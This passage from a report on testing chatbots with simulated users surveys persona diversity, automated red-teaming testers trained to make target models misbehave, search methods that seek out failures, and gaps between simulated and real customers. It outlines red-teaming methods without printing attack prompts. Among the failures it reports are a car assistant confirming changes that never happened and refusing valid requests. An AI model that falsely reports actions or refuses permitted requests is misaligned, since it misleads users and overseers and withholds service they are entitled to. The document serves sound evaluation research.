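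Tests can also vary in wording while repeating the same ideas. Karouzos and colleagues took 16 answers to each request and found that the effective number of distinct meanings fell from about 3.4 in the base model to 1.8 after training, while the variety of wording stayed stable or rose. A bank customer who is "worried about an unexpected fee" may test the same thing as one who is "confused by a charge on my statement". *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports that meaning generally changed most at moderate temperatures. At a temperature of 2, some models wrote fragmented text in which the words varied but no new idea developed.

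*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that raising the temperature did increase the measured variety of answers. In *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026), models answered each prompt a hundred times with a single-word association. At a temperature of 2, two small models averaged 33.8 and 27.5 different answers, compared with 38.4 for people, but a larger model averaged only 2.6. Nonsense also has less chance to build up in a one-word answer than in a test scenario, which may run to hundreds of tokens.

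### Different personas, similar people

A common workaround is to give each simulated user a different persona. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested how well this works by building 1,144 personas from 26 attributes, including age, country, politics and hobbies. Eight models played all of the personas in three tasks: a 44-item personality questionnaire, 131 moral judgements and short self-introductions. For the questionnaire, the researchers could compare the models' answers with those of 2,058 people in the United States.

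They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and measured three properties of the resulting cloud of points. To measure *coverage*, they drew a sphere around each real person, just large enough to reach a fixed number of that person's nearest neighbours, and calculated the share of spheres that contained at least one simulated person. *Uniformity* is about 0.5 when the simulated people are scattered naturally and approaches 1 when they clump together. *Complexity* is an estimate of the number of independent ways in which neighbouring points differ. The table gives these results for four of the models, along with *fidelity*, the correlation between the personality traits a persona was supposed to have and those its answers expressed.

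| | Coverage | Uniformity | Complexity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | n/a |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 |

No model matched real people on all three of uniformity, complexity and coverage. CoSER-Llama-8B, which was further trained to play characters, chose the middle option for 84% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her scored very well on uniformity and complexity, but its coverage was only 0.06, which means the people it invented varied in ways that real people mostly don't. A tester who used a single score for variety could have ranked it best.

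Adding personas didn't solve the problem. When Xiao and colleagues increased the number from 50 to 1,100, coverage and complexity rose only slightly and the clumping got worse. The models seem to use little of what a persona contains. On average, 89% of self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. A bank could specify hundreds of elderly customers on low incomes and still get conversations that aren't affected by age or income.

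Xiao and colleagues also describe a trade-off between fidelity to each persona and realistic variety across the whole set. The five models with fidelity above 0.9 exaggerated the differences between personas. Personas assigned a high level of a trait differed from those assigned a low level by an average of 7.7 to 13.7 standard deviations, whereas a gap of 2 counts as "huge" in the psychological literature they cite. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because that literature concerns groups such as men and women, not people selected for opposite personalities. Selection alone would put the top and bottom thirds of a population about 4 standard deviations apart on a normally distributed trait, but the models' gaps were still much larger. A simulated "impatient customer" may be so impatient that the chatbot is never tested on the many customers who are only mildly impatient.

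The least faithful model also had the worst coverage, so low fidelity did not prevent the collapse. The severity of the collapse also depended on the task, since CoSER-Llama-8B used the widest range of answers of any model on the moral questions. The study included no general-purpose model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it did not measure how strongly the best current models collapse.

### Testers that learn from success

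Some researchers train the model that writes the tests. It tries to make the target chatbot misbehave, a grader scores the chatbot's reply, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model may therefore find one approach that works and keep using it.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, saw tests repeat themselves when they trained a tester and a target in alternation. They tried two remedies that keep the choice of tokens varied, but, as with temperature, these did little to vary the approach. One helped slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged.

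Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the narrowing in three training runs. The tester wrote eight attempts at each of 26 goals, and Tava measured how much the eight differed in meaning. By the end of training, variety had fallen to 63%, 61% and 63% of the untrained model's level, while success on the first attempt had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. One broad type of framing grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late. The narrowing wasn't immediate, and in two runs variety rose well above its starting level before it fell.

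The attempts grew longer, and long texts tend to score as more alike, so length may explain part of the measured decline. Comparing attempts of similar length raised the retained share to between 68% and 72%. Tava also decided to stop after seeing interim results, which can make the findings look more certain than they are. Tava ran no comparison with a target that stayed fixed during training, so the experiment can't show whether the changing target contributed to the narrowing.

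In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) compared trained testers with one another and found that the more successful ones also produced more varied successful attempts. This appears to be the opposite of Tava's finding, but Tava compared each model with its own untrained version. When Padmakumar and colleagues made that comparison, the untrained model's successful attempts were on average slightly more varied than those of the best trained models. Neither study shows that training for success alone adds variety.

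The studies' designs also help explain why one found a large loss and the other a small one. Padmakumar and colleagues supplied variety from outside, with 36,220 training instructions that each combined a specific example of a goal with a suggested approach. Tava deliberately suggested no approaches and measured repeated attempts from the same instruction. Tava also counted failed attempts, which Padmakumar and colleagues left out of their measure. The link between success and variety in their results may simply reflect bad training runs, which can produce a model that both fails and repeats itself. They ran each configuration only once, so it is hard to know.

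### What repetition costs

A simple formula shows how far repetition shrinks a set of tests. Suppose a tester has *k* scenarios and runs *m* variants of each, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two variants of the same scenario. If *r* is 0, the variants are independent, and if *r* is 1, all variants of a scenario pass or fail together. For estimating the failure rate, the effective number of independent tests is

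*km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The denominator is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the estimated rate. With 100 scenarios, 100 variants of each and *r* = 0.5, this factor is 50.5, so 10,000 conversations are equivalent to about 198 independent tests. If none of them failed, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper limit of roughly 1.5% on the failure rate, not 0.03%.

More variants would hardly help, because the effective number of tests approaches *k*/*r*, which is 200 here, as *m* grows. Even a million variants of each scenario could add only two more effective tests. Ten variants of each would have given 182 at a tenth of the cost. Doubling the number of scenarios to 200, with 50 variants of each, would give 392 from the same 10,000 conversations.

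The result depends heavily on *r*, which testers have to estimate from their own results. In a study by Xiao and colleagues, models wrote three self-introductions for each persona, and the correlation within a persona ranged from 0.17 to 0.51, depending on the model. At those values, the 10,000 conversations would count for about 561 and 194 tests. This is only a rough guide, because those correlations are for features of language, and failures may be more or less closely tied to the scenario.

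Tava's analysis accounted for the same problem by treating the eight attempts at each goal as one unit when calculating uncertainty, instead of counting 208 separate attempts. This kind of correction still assumes the groups are independent. If a model wrote all 100 scenarios and forty of them are the same complaint about a fee, the effective sample size is even smaller.

### How many failures are still unseen?

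A tester also needs to know when further testing has stopped being worthwhile. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next test will reveal a new failure type:

chance of a new type ≈ (failure types seen exactly once) / (tests run)

If 12 failure types each appeared only once in 1,000 tests, the estimated chance that the next test will reveal a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%. The estimate treats the next test like one picked at random from the 1,000, and exactly 12 of those showed a type that the other 999 missed. The same reasoning suggests that another 1,000 tests would reveal at most about 12 new types, and probably fewer, because each discovery leaves less to find.

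The estimate depends on how people sort the failures. If they treat "quoted the wrong fee" and "quoted last year's fee" as separate types, more types will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Running many variants of each scenario also distorts the estimate. A fault that only the widow's scenario triggers may show up in 60 of its 100 variants. It then no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate falls even though the tester has explored no new situations. It is safer to count each scenario once, however many variants it has.

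Most importantly, the estimate covers only failures that the test generator can trigger. Suppose a chatbot has 50 failure types. One generator keeps returning to the same few situations and can trigger only ten of them. After 1,000 tests it has triggered each of the ten several times, so the estimate is zero. A more varied generator can trigger all 50. After 1,000 tests it has found 35, 12 of them only once, so its estimate is 1.2%. A manager who used the first generator and stopped testing when the estimate reached zero would miss 40 failure types.

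## Which ways of adding variety reach more failures?

More varied tests help only if they expose faults that a narrower set would have missed. Researchers have proposed many ways to add variety, but most measured how much the tests differed, and only a few counted failures. The methods also differ in how much they leave to the language model. Some ask it to be less predictable, while others have ordinary software choose what goes into each test and leave the model only the wording.

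### Grids of features

A grid keeps the model from defaulting to its typical customer. The tester lists the features in which requests can differ and the values each feature can take, and software picks a combination for the model to put into words. Content features describe what the user wants, such as a type of venue, a price range or a minimum rating. Style features describe how the user asks, for example politely, in slang or indirectly. Perturbations are small distortions, such as a missing word, a typing error or a word that sounds like the right one, which imitates faulty speech recognition. One combination might be a curt request for a hospital with words missing.

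Grids soon become too large to run in full. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of eight features with at least five values each. Even with only five values each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 combinations, which would take more than 22 days to run at five seconds per test. Running tests in parallel would shorten the wait, but at a hypothetical price of $0.10 per test, testing each new version would still cost about $39,000.

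The grids in their experiments vary widely in size. The smallest, for checking whether models give unsafe answers, has 5,600 combinations and would take less than eight hours to test in full. The grid for a navigation assistant has 11.7 million combinations and would take nearly two years. The grid for an assistant that controls a car's lights, windows and heating has 1.87 billion and would take almost three centuries.

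A standard compromise is to choose tests so that every combination of values for any four features occurs at least once. On four of the five systems that Sorokin and colleagues tested, this method found about as many failures as picking combinations at random. On the fifth, it found more than twice as many, but in equal-sized samples of failures from each method, its failures fell into about half as many groups.

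A grid also varies only the features and values the tester thought to list. If "recently bereaved" isn't one of them, a widow who needs to close her husband's account will never appear, however many combinations the software runs. New combinations don't always test something new, either. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle conflicting instructions, counts only distinct base scenarios towards its sample size, so fifty variants of the same scenario count as one. Its rules forbid producing scenarios by script, and a program compares the wording across the whole collection to catch batches built from one template.

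That rule makes sense for estimating a rate, but it is too strict for finding faults, because a change of wording alone can cause a failure. One car-control prototype refused a harmless request that included the words "kill the fan", probably because a filter classified the slang as a threat.

### Asking for less likely answers

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling for models that repeat themselves, for example by telling the same joke about coffee each time they are asked for one. The tester asks the model for several outputs at once, each with an estimate of its probability, and can then ask for or keep the less probable ones. This helps because the typical response to a request for a *distribution* of bank customers is a list with some variety, while a request for one customer tends to produce the most typical customer.

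In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and more capable models benefited more. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a version of the method to write starting points for tests of agents that operate a computer. Replacing it with separate single requests made the starting points less varied, and the effect was again larger for more capable models.

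Some of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from asking for many outputs in one request, which keeps the earlier outputs in the model's context. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers at once. With GPT-4o and up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and verbalized sampling 87.2%. With a small Llama model, verbalized sampling was slightly ahead, at 93.8% against 92.4%. In a different set-up that used verbalized sampling's original prompt, it led by about six percentage points with Llama and one with GPT-4o, but both methods had lower coverage. A tester who sends a thousand separate requests should probably try asking for fifty scenarios at a time before adding probabilities.

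### Remembering earlier outputs

A model repeats itself across separate requests partly because it has no record of its previous answers. Lingo and Chhajer's method, Dynamic Context Evolution, adds that record. For each new idea, the model estimates the probability that another model would produce it, and software discards the idea if that probability is 10% or more. The software then converts the remaining ideas into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and rejects any that are too similar to a stored idea.

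Each new request depends on the ideas already in the store. It lists the ten latest ideas as off-limits and identifies crowded areas and neglected categories. Successive requests also rotate through four instructions: fill a gap, reverse an assumption behind recent ideas, borrow from an unrelated industry, or work under an extreme constraint.

When Lingo and Chhajer generated 1,000 exam questions in batches without any part of their method, 34% of those in the last fifty batches were near-duplicates of questions from the first fifty. The full method reduced this to zero and cost about 50 cents per thousand candidates. The zero was guaranteed, because the software rejected ideas above a similarity of 0.85, the same limit that defined a near-duplicate. A check with a different embedding model also found none, but it covered packaging ideas, fewer than 1% of which were near-duplicates even without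 the method.

The number of distinct groups of ideas is more informative. In single runs on packaging, rejecting duplicates without changing the requests gave 9 groups, while the full method gave 18. Rejection only removes ideas, so it makes sense that changing the requests helps the model find new ones. However, the count depends on the minimum group size. When the minimum was three ideas instead of five, the plain requests produced more groups than the full method, perhaps because repetitive ideas split into many small groups.

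In chatbot testing, I would most question the filter that rejects obvious ideas. It would have rejected 852 of 1,000 packaging ideas generated from plain requests, even though 826 of those 852 resembled no earlier idea. The model's estimates also had almost no correlation with how typical an idea was (−0.065). A customer disputing a fee is an obvious scenario, but a bank should still test it. It seems safer to keep the memory and the changing requests, drop the filter, and check separately that common situations are included. Lingo and Chhajer measured ideas, not chatbot failures, so we don't know how many more failures their method would expose.

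### Personas that cover the whole range

With a persona, the model fills in a whole person instead of a list of values. This can add circumstances that no grid contains, but it also gives the model more room to fall back on typical people. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* (2026) reports that personas made machine-written harmful comments more varied with every model tested. But *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) found that even prompts based on very detailed personas fell significantly short in variety. Both studies relied mainly on measures of wording, which can vary while the ideas stay the same.

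Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that testers often simulate the wrong kind of population for a stress test, which needs some persona close to every combination of traits that could occur, however rare. A simulated population that matches the real one is right for estimating how often the chatbot fails, but it can leave out rare users. If 1% of a bank's customers refuse to trust anything a machine tells them, a matching set of 25 personas would probably include none of them.

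Paglieri and colleagues' generator is code that takes a short description of the users and a few axes along which they might differ, such as budget and diet. First, a language model sketches the people one after another and decides roughly where each belongs on the axes. Then it expands all the sketches into full personas in parallel. The researchers ran 500 rounds of an automated search in which another model rewrote the code, and kept the versions that produced the most varied populations. Language models are bad at choosing positions on the axes. Most of the best versions, like a grid, had software set each person's position before the model wrote anything, using a quasi-random sequence, which spreads points more evenly than chance does.

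To measure variety, the researchers had every persona fill in a questionnaire and turned the answers into a point in space. They used six measures:

- the share of the space that lies near some persona
- the volume of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points
- the average distance between two personas
- the smallest distance between any two
- the size of the largest empty region
- the departure from an even spread

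On ten questionnaires that the search had not used, the best generator beat all four alternatives on every measure. It covered 82% of the space, compared with 44% to 73% for the alternatives. Its personas also covered 63% of the range found among 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test. The best alternative, a generator that a frontier model wrote when asked for diversity, covered 54%. A further sample of real people covered 91%, so the personas still missed a good deal of human variety.

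These results concern questionnaire answers, and a population that gives varied answers may not expose varied failures in a chatbot. Paglieri and colleagues came closest to testing a product when they had 25 personas react to a fixed plan from an imaginary food-delivery app or relocation assistant. A grader collected the complaints and sorted them into kinds. The best generator's personas raised 77% of the kinds for the food app and 79% for the relocation assistant, while the strongest alternative reached 74% on both. A designer could easily miss some of these problems, such as older customers who can order only by landline, or a visa timetable that clashes with school enrolment. But the plans couldn't reply, so the study didn't test a running chatbot. The percentages are also shares of the kinds found by all the methods combined, so they leave out any that every method missed.

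"Covering the range" can mean filling the space of possible personas or choosing personas that are as far apart as possible. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. About 90% of candidate personas lay within a fixed distance of some member of a space-filling set, compared with 0.2% for the most widely separated set. The widely separated set did well on creative tasks such as thinking of uses for a tin can, where it raised the variety of answers by 79% over using no personas. But a bank that relied on it to test a chatbot would simulate hardly any ordinary customers.

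### Users who don't cooperate

Simulated users tend to be patient and helpful, so they don't put the chatbot in many of the situations where it might fail. Tests by Negi and colleagues showed that adversarial users can make an assistant fail far more often. Mayr and colleagues also counted the types of error. They ran ten conversations with ChatChecker's standard personas and ten with its challenging ones, and repeated this five times.

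One target was an assistant that guides people through setting a goal. Ten conversations with standard users exposed 3.8 types of error on average, and ten with challenging users exposed 11.8. Challenging users also had longer conversations, which gave the assistant more chances to go wrong, but errors per reply still rose from 0.03 to 0.13. For the other target, a tourist-information bot, the number of error types rose only from 14.4 to 15.6. This bot already broke down in about seven of ten conversations with standard users, so there were probably fewer new types of error for challenging users to expose.

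These error counts are uncertain because the detector that produced them makes many mistakes. It misjudged about a third of the replies in an English benchmark, and on Japanese data it identified exactly the right set of error types only 19% of the time. A false alarm can add an error type that never occurred, and this is more likely in longer conversations. Mayr and colleagues confirmed by hand that the challenging users caused relevant breakdowns, so the direction of the result for the goal-setting assistant seems right even if 11.8 is too high.

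### Search that avoids its own past

The best evidence on failures themselves comes from STELLAR-D, which Sorokin and colleagues published in September 2026. Their earlier program, STELLAR, searched a grid for combinations that make a chatbot fail, but it tended to keep returning to the most productive areas. STELLAR-D also rewards distance from failures it has already found. It works as follows:

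1. The program picks a value for each feature and stores the combination as a feature vector, a list of numbers. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, for example, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. Rules remove nonsense, such as a hospital with a preferred cuisine.
2. A language model turns the vector into an utterance. For an Italian bar, a rating of 4 and a polite tone, it might produce "Could you find me please an Italian bar, rated 4".
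3. The program sends the utterance to the target and records the response.
4. A grader scores the response. For the car assistants, the program also checks whether the venue or the new state of the car matches the request, and a score below 0.75 on either count is a failure. Another score measures how far the utterance is from its nearest neighbour in an archive of earlier failures.
5. A new failure enters the archive if it is different enough from everything already there.
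6. The program creates new tests by mixing the features of promising ones and changing a few at random. It also replaces some of the non-failing tests with fresh combinations. One version draws these at random, while the "greedy" version draws several candidates and takes the one furthest from the archive.

Sorokin and colleagues evaluated five systems in 18 configurations, each pairing a system with a language model, and ran more than a million tests. Every search lasted two hours. To compare variety, they pooled the failures from all methods and used software to group them by similarity. The table gives averages over the models for four of the systems, and its diversified search is the greedy version.

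| System | Failures: STELLAR | Failures: diversified | Failures: random | Groups reached: STELLAR | Groups reached: diversified | Groups reached: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of bare models | 207 | 120 | 77 | 50% | 58% | 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 | 91 | 50 | 75% | 86% | 82% |
| Navigation, BMW | 196 | 147 | 125 | 94% | 99% | 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 | 50 | 25 | 47% | 50% | 54% |

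On these systems, rewarding distance reduced the number of failures found by between a quarter and nearly half, but reached more groups. The methods differed little on the fifth system, BMW's car-control prototype. The diversified search found 147 failures there and random testing found 144, and every method reached 95% or 96% of the groups. Over all five systems, the diversified search and random testing each reached 78% of the groups on average, and STELLAR reached 72%.

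The percentages come from samples of equal size, so they don't show that random testing is just as good at finding different faults. For each configuration, Sorokin and colleagues cut every method's failures down to the number that the least successful method had found. This is a fair way to compare how varied a typical handful of failures is, but a tester with two hours gets to keep all of them. The diversified search usually found more failures than random testing did, so its full set should reach more groups on most systems. By the same argument, STELLAR's still larger set might reach as many groups as the diversified one, or more. The equal-sized samples don't show which method reaches the most groups in a fixed time, which is what a tester would most like to know.

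Groups of similar failures don't always match types of failure, because the software formed them by comparing the text of requests and replies. It could separate two requests with the same fault because one was about headlights and the other about heating. The researchers showed the groups from one version of BMW's car-control prototype to a company expert, who merged them into six types. The most common was carrying out only part of a request. The others were leaving things off when the driver wanted them on, asking needless questions, changing things nobody had mentioned, confirming changes that hadn't happened and refusing valid requests. The expert considered all six realistic.

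Every test in the study was a single request with a single reply, so the search could not find faults that appear only after several exchanges. Sorokin and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. The search also depends on the grader's accuracy. Because it favors requests whose replies score low, it will favor those the grader wrongly marks down as much as those the chatbot actually fails.

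### People steering the machine

Testers can also have a machine produce variations and a person decide which to pursue. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) studied this for red teaming, first without people. The baseline program rewrote harmful requests by combining a category of risk with a style of attack, and 15.3% of its attempts succeeded on average across six models. When the program also generated an expert persona to suit each request, success rose to 22.3% and the wording became slightly more varied. Generated personas of ordinary users added more variety but raised success only to 16.0%. Using one hand-written expert persona throughout gave the highest success rate, 25.7%, with slightly less variety. As with STELLAR, the method that kept to one productive approach succeeded most often.

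Deng and colleagues then gave an interactive version to 11 people who test AI systems for a living. The participants wrote personas and received machine-made variations of test requests, which they could edit. All 11 said the program had suggested directions they would not have thought of, even though it was working from their own personas. Several were more willing to explore harmful topics through an invented character than through a persona based on themselves. One participant noted that most of the variations sounded like an outsider describing a group.

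Participants who made more edits to the variations had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). Deng and colleagues suggest that working on promising variations works better than writing more personas. They may be right, but with only 11 participants the 95% confidence intervals are wide (0.35 to 0.94 and −0.91 to −0.14). The session lasted about half an hour, so writing personas left less time for editing. Participants may also have edited more because their attacks were already working. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts. Everyone tried manual testing and the grid before the personas, so the study can't separate the effect of each method from the effect of the order.

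### The price of variety

A varied test set gives a misleading failure rate, because it contains far more unusual users than the product does. Suppose that a group making up 0.1% of use gets a bad answer 40% of the time, and everyone else 0.2% of the time. A tester runs 10,000 conversations, half of them with simulated members of the small group. About 2,000 of those fail, along with 10 of the others, so the test shows a failure rate of 20.1%. The real rate is

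0.001 × 40% + 0.999 × 0.2% ≈ 0.24%

The tester can correct for the mix by giving each failure a weight. If group *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of real use and *qᵢ* of the tests, and *kᵢ* of the *n* tests are failures in that group, then

estimated real failure rate = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*) × *kᵢ*

Each failure in the small group has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each of the others has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. The 2,000 failures in the small group then count as 4, and the 10 others count as about 20. The total is about 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%.

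The even mix is still worth having, because the small group accounts for a sixth of all failures but only a thousandth of use. Ten thousand conversations drawn in proportion to real use would include about ten with this group and four failures among them, too few to learn much from. A thousand would have a two-in-three chance of including no failures from the group. The even mix does make the estimate of the overall rate somewhat less precise, because the estimate then depends mostly on 10 failures among everyone else instead of about 20.

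The shares *pᵢ* needed for reweighting have to come from records of real use. A company can draw a random sample of its conversations and sort them into the same groups as its tests. Rare groups need a large sample, since 1,000 conversations would contain about one from a group that makes up 0.1%. Errors in the shares can greatly change the estimated overall failure rate. If that group's true share were 1%, the overall rate would be 0.6%, two and a half times the estimate. Some groups are also hard to recognise in the records. A recently bereaved customer, for example, may never mention the death. An outside auditor usually has no records, but can still report the failure rate for each group or show how the overall rate would change under different assumptions about the shares.

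Paglieri and colleagues point out that a population covering the full range can be resampled to match any real one. This works only if the population includes ordinary users, because weighting can't make up for a group with no tests. A set of personas pushed to the extremes, like the most widely separated one that Moon and colleagues built, therefore could not represent a bank's customers.

These weights also cannot correct the results of a search such as STELLAR-D, because they adjust only the balance between groups, while the search also favors tests within each group that are likely to fail. If a tester finds a fault this way and wants to know how common it is, they have to run a fresh random sample of conversations from each group.

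## Do simulated users behave like the people they replace?

Weighting test results by how common each kind of customer is can correct for an unrepresentative mix, but only if the simulated customers behave like the real ones. Researchers check this by giving people and simulated users the same tasks with the same target chatbot. Two detailed comparisons from 2026 used τ-bench (tau-bench), a customer-service test.

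### A test with one right answer

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents that work for an imaginary online shop or airline. The agent can look up and change records in a database and must follow a written policy. A language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent cannot see. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts.

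After the conversation, software checks whether the database exactly matches the one correct result and whether the agent's messages contain the required facts, in this case the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent passes only if both checks succeed. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues wrote the instructions so that the policy allowed only one result. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates for ambiguities.

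A pass doesn't guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent might pass even if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it. But the fixed checks are useful for comparing simulated customers with real people, because a more lenient or harsher grader can't be the reason the success rate changes.

### Predicting how often customers succeed

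Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) began *Lost in Simulation* by changing only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o was always the agent and attempted all the retail tasks. It succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude 3.7 Sonnet played the customer, 67.8% with GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company could easily mistake a difference of nearly nine points for an improvement in its product. However, each figure is an average of only three runs, and the tasks may have been in Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data.

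They then had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer in 18 of the tasks. To choose the 18, they ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from tasks the agent never passed to tasks it passed every time. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50% by design. With people in the United States, it was 45.2%.

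The 67% to 76% figures above come from a different and easier set of tasks, so they are not comparable with 45.2%. On the same 18 tasks, the average difference was only about five points.

That average hides larger errors in opposite directions. The tasks that the agent never passed with a simulated customer had a success rate of 30.8% with people, while those it had passed three times in five had a rate of 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling out, Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error:

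calibration error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* is the success rate with people at difficulty level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated customers, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. An error of zero would mean the simulated customers matched the success rate with people at every level. For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that fails a task five times in a row might still pass it occasionally, so its results would tend to improve on a second set of runs, even with the same simulated customer. If the agent's true success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, tasks with five failures would have an average true rate of 1/7, or 14%, and tasks with five passes would average 86%. Repeating the simulation would then, on its own, produce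 a calibration error of about 8.6 points or more.

This is only a rough guide, because the true rates may not be spread evenly. Chance doesn't seem to explain everything, since 30.8% is well above 14%, and 39.0% is well below the 57% we would expect for tasks passed three times in five. But the 30.8% and 39.0% figures are each based on only three tasks.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem by averaging results over many simulators before sorting the tasks by difficulty. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, with three conversations for each of the 165 tasks, and tested 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, up to 77.8% of the time.

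Some of the models still predicted success quite well. Zhou and colleagues collected the human conversations in three batches, each from different people, and used the differences between batches as a benchmark. The calibration error between people was 8.1 points, the same as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was 8.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.6 for GPT-4o, but 33.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo. A company can therefore get a useful estimate from a simulator that it has checked against people on similar tasks, but without that check it can't tell whether the simulator is accurate.

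### Which customers the prediction fits

A simulator can be accurate on average but wrong about a particular group. Seshadri and colleagues recruited about 40 people for most combinations of age and either dialect or country. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
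|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| African American English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%, which almost matched its rate with speakers of Standard American English but was more than ten points higher than its rate with speakers of African American English. With the second group, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as exchanging an item for the wrong version. The difference in success rates remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because they recruited by race and dialect together, they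 can't tell how much of the difference is due to dialect.

The differences between countries are less certain. Success rates among younger participants did not differ significantly between countries. Calibration error also tends to be higher in small groups, because the formula counts random deviations in either direction as error. Comparing the two American dialect groups with each other is therefore safer than comparing them with the smaller groups from India, Kenya and Nigeria.

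Changing the simulated customer's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. When Seshadri and colleagues told it to use fewer polite phrases, the error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it a typical first name and a home city reduced the error by 7.9 points for India, increased it by 8.6 for Kenya and made almost no difference for Nigeria. Adding these details to a persona may therefore not make it behave more like real customers from that place.

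### Too polite and too well organised

To measure how closely simulated customers resembled people, Zhou and colleagues gave each simulator a score out of 100. The score is the average of six parts: communication style, the way it gives information, the way it seeks clarification, its reaction to errors, its prediction of the agent's success, and its ratings of the agent. The first four parts compare how common certain features are. If a feature appears at rate *M* in the simulator's messages and rate *H* in people's, the match is

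100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a match score of about 48 on this measure. People compared with one another scored 92.7 overall, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

Real customers wrote three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o as the simulated customer. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. One person typed only those two details and later could not say which order it was. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't have the order number, and then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. It finished in three turns, while the person needed eight.

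The simulated customers were also more tolerant than people. When an agent opened the wrong booking, one human customer twice replied "Wrong reservation". In the same task, GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised and told the agent to add three bags to a booking for a different trip.

Zhou and colleagues argue that simulated customers put the agent in "easy mode", because it rarely has to deal with missing information, impatience or complaints. This is a plausible reason for the higher success rates, but they did not test it by changing one behaviour at a time. Their measure of reactions to errors is also crude, since it counts words such as "unacceptable" anywhere in a conversation, rather than only after the agent makes a mistake.

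The real gap between simulated and human users could be larger or smaller than the measured one. The human participants were also playing a role, and someone who has actually lost money on a flight may be less patient than a paid volunteer. The researchers also used a language model to remove conversations in which participants seemed careless or strayed from their instructions. Some real customers are careless, so this filter may have made people look more like the simulators.

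Simulated users show similar habits outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people who were planning trips, meals, gifts or ways to learn a skill, and compared them with 1,856 simulated ones. They classed the user's language as polite in 99.8% of the simulated conversations and 4.7% of the human ones. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice 95.6% of the time, compared with 13.6% for people. They also wrote nearly five times as much per turn as people did.

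### Ratings and stronger models

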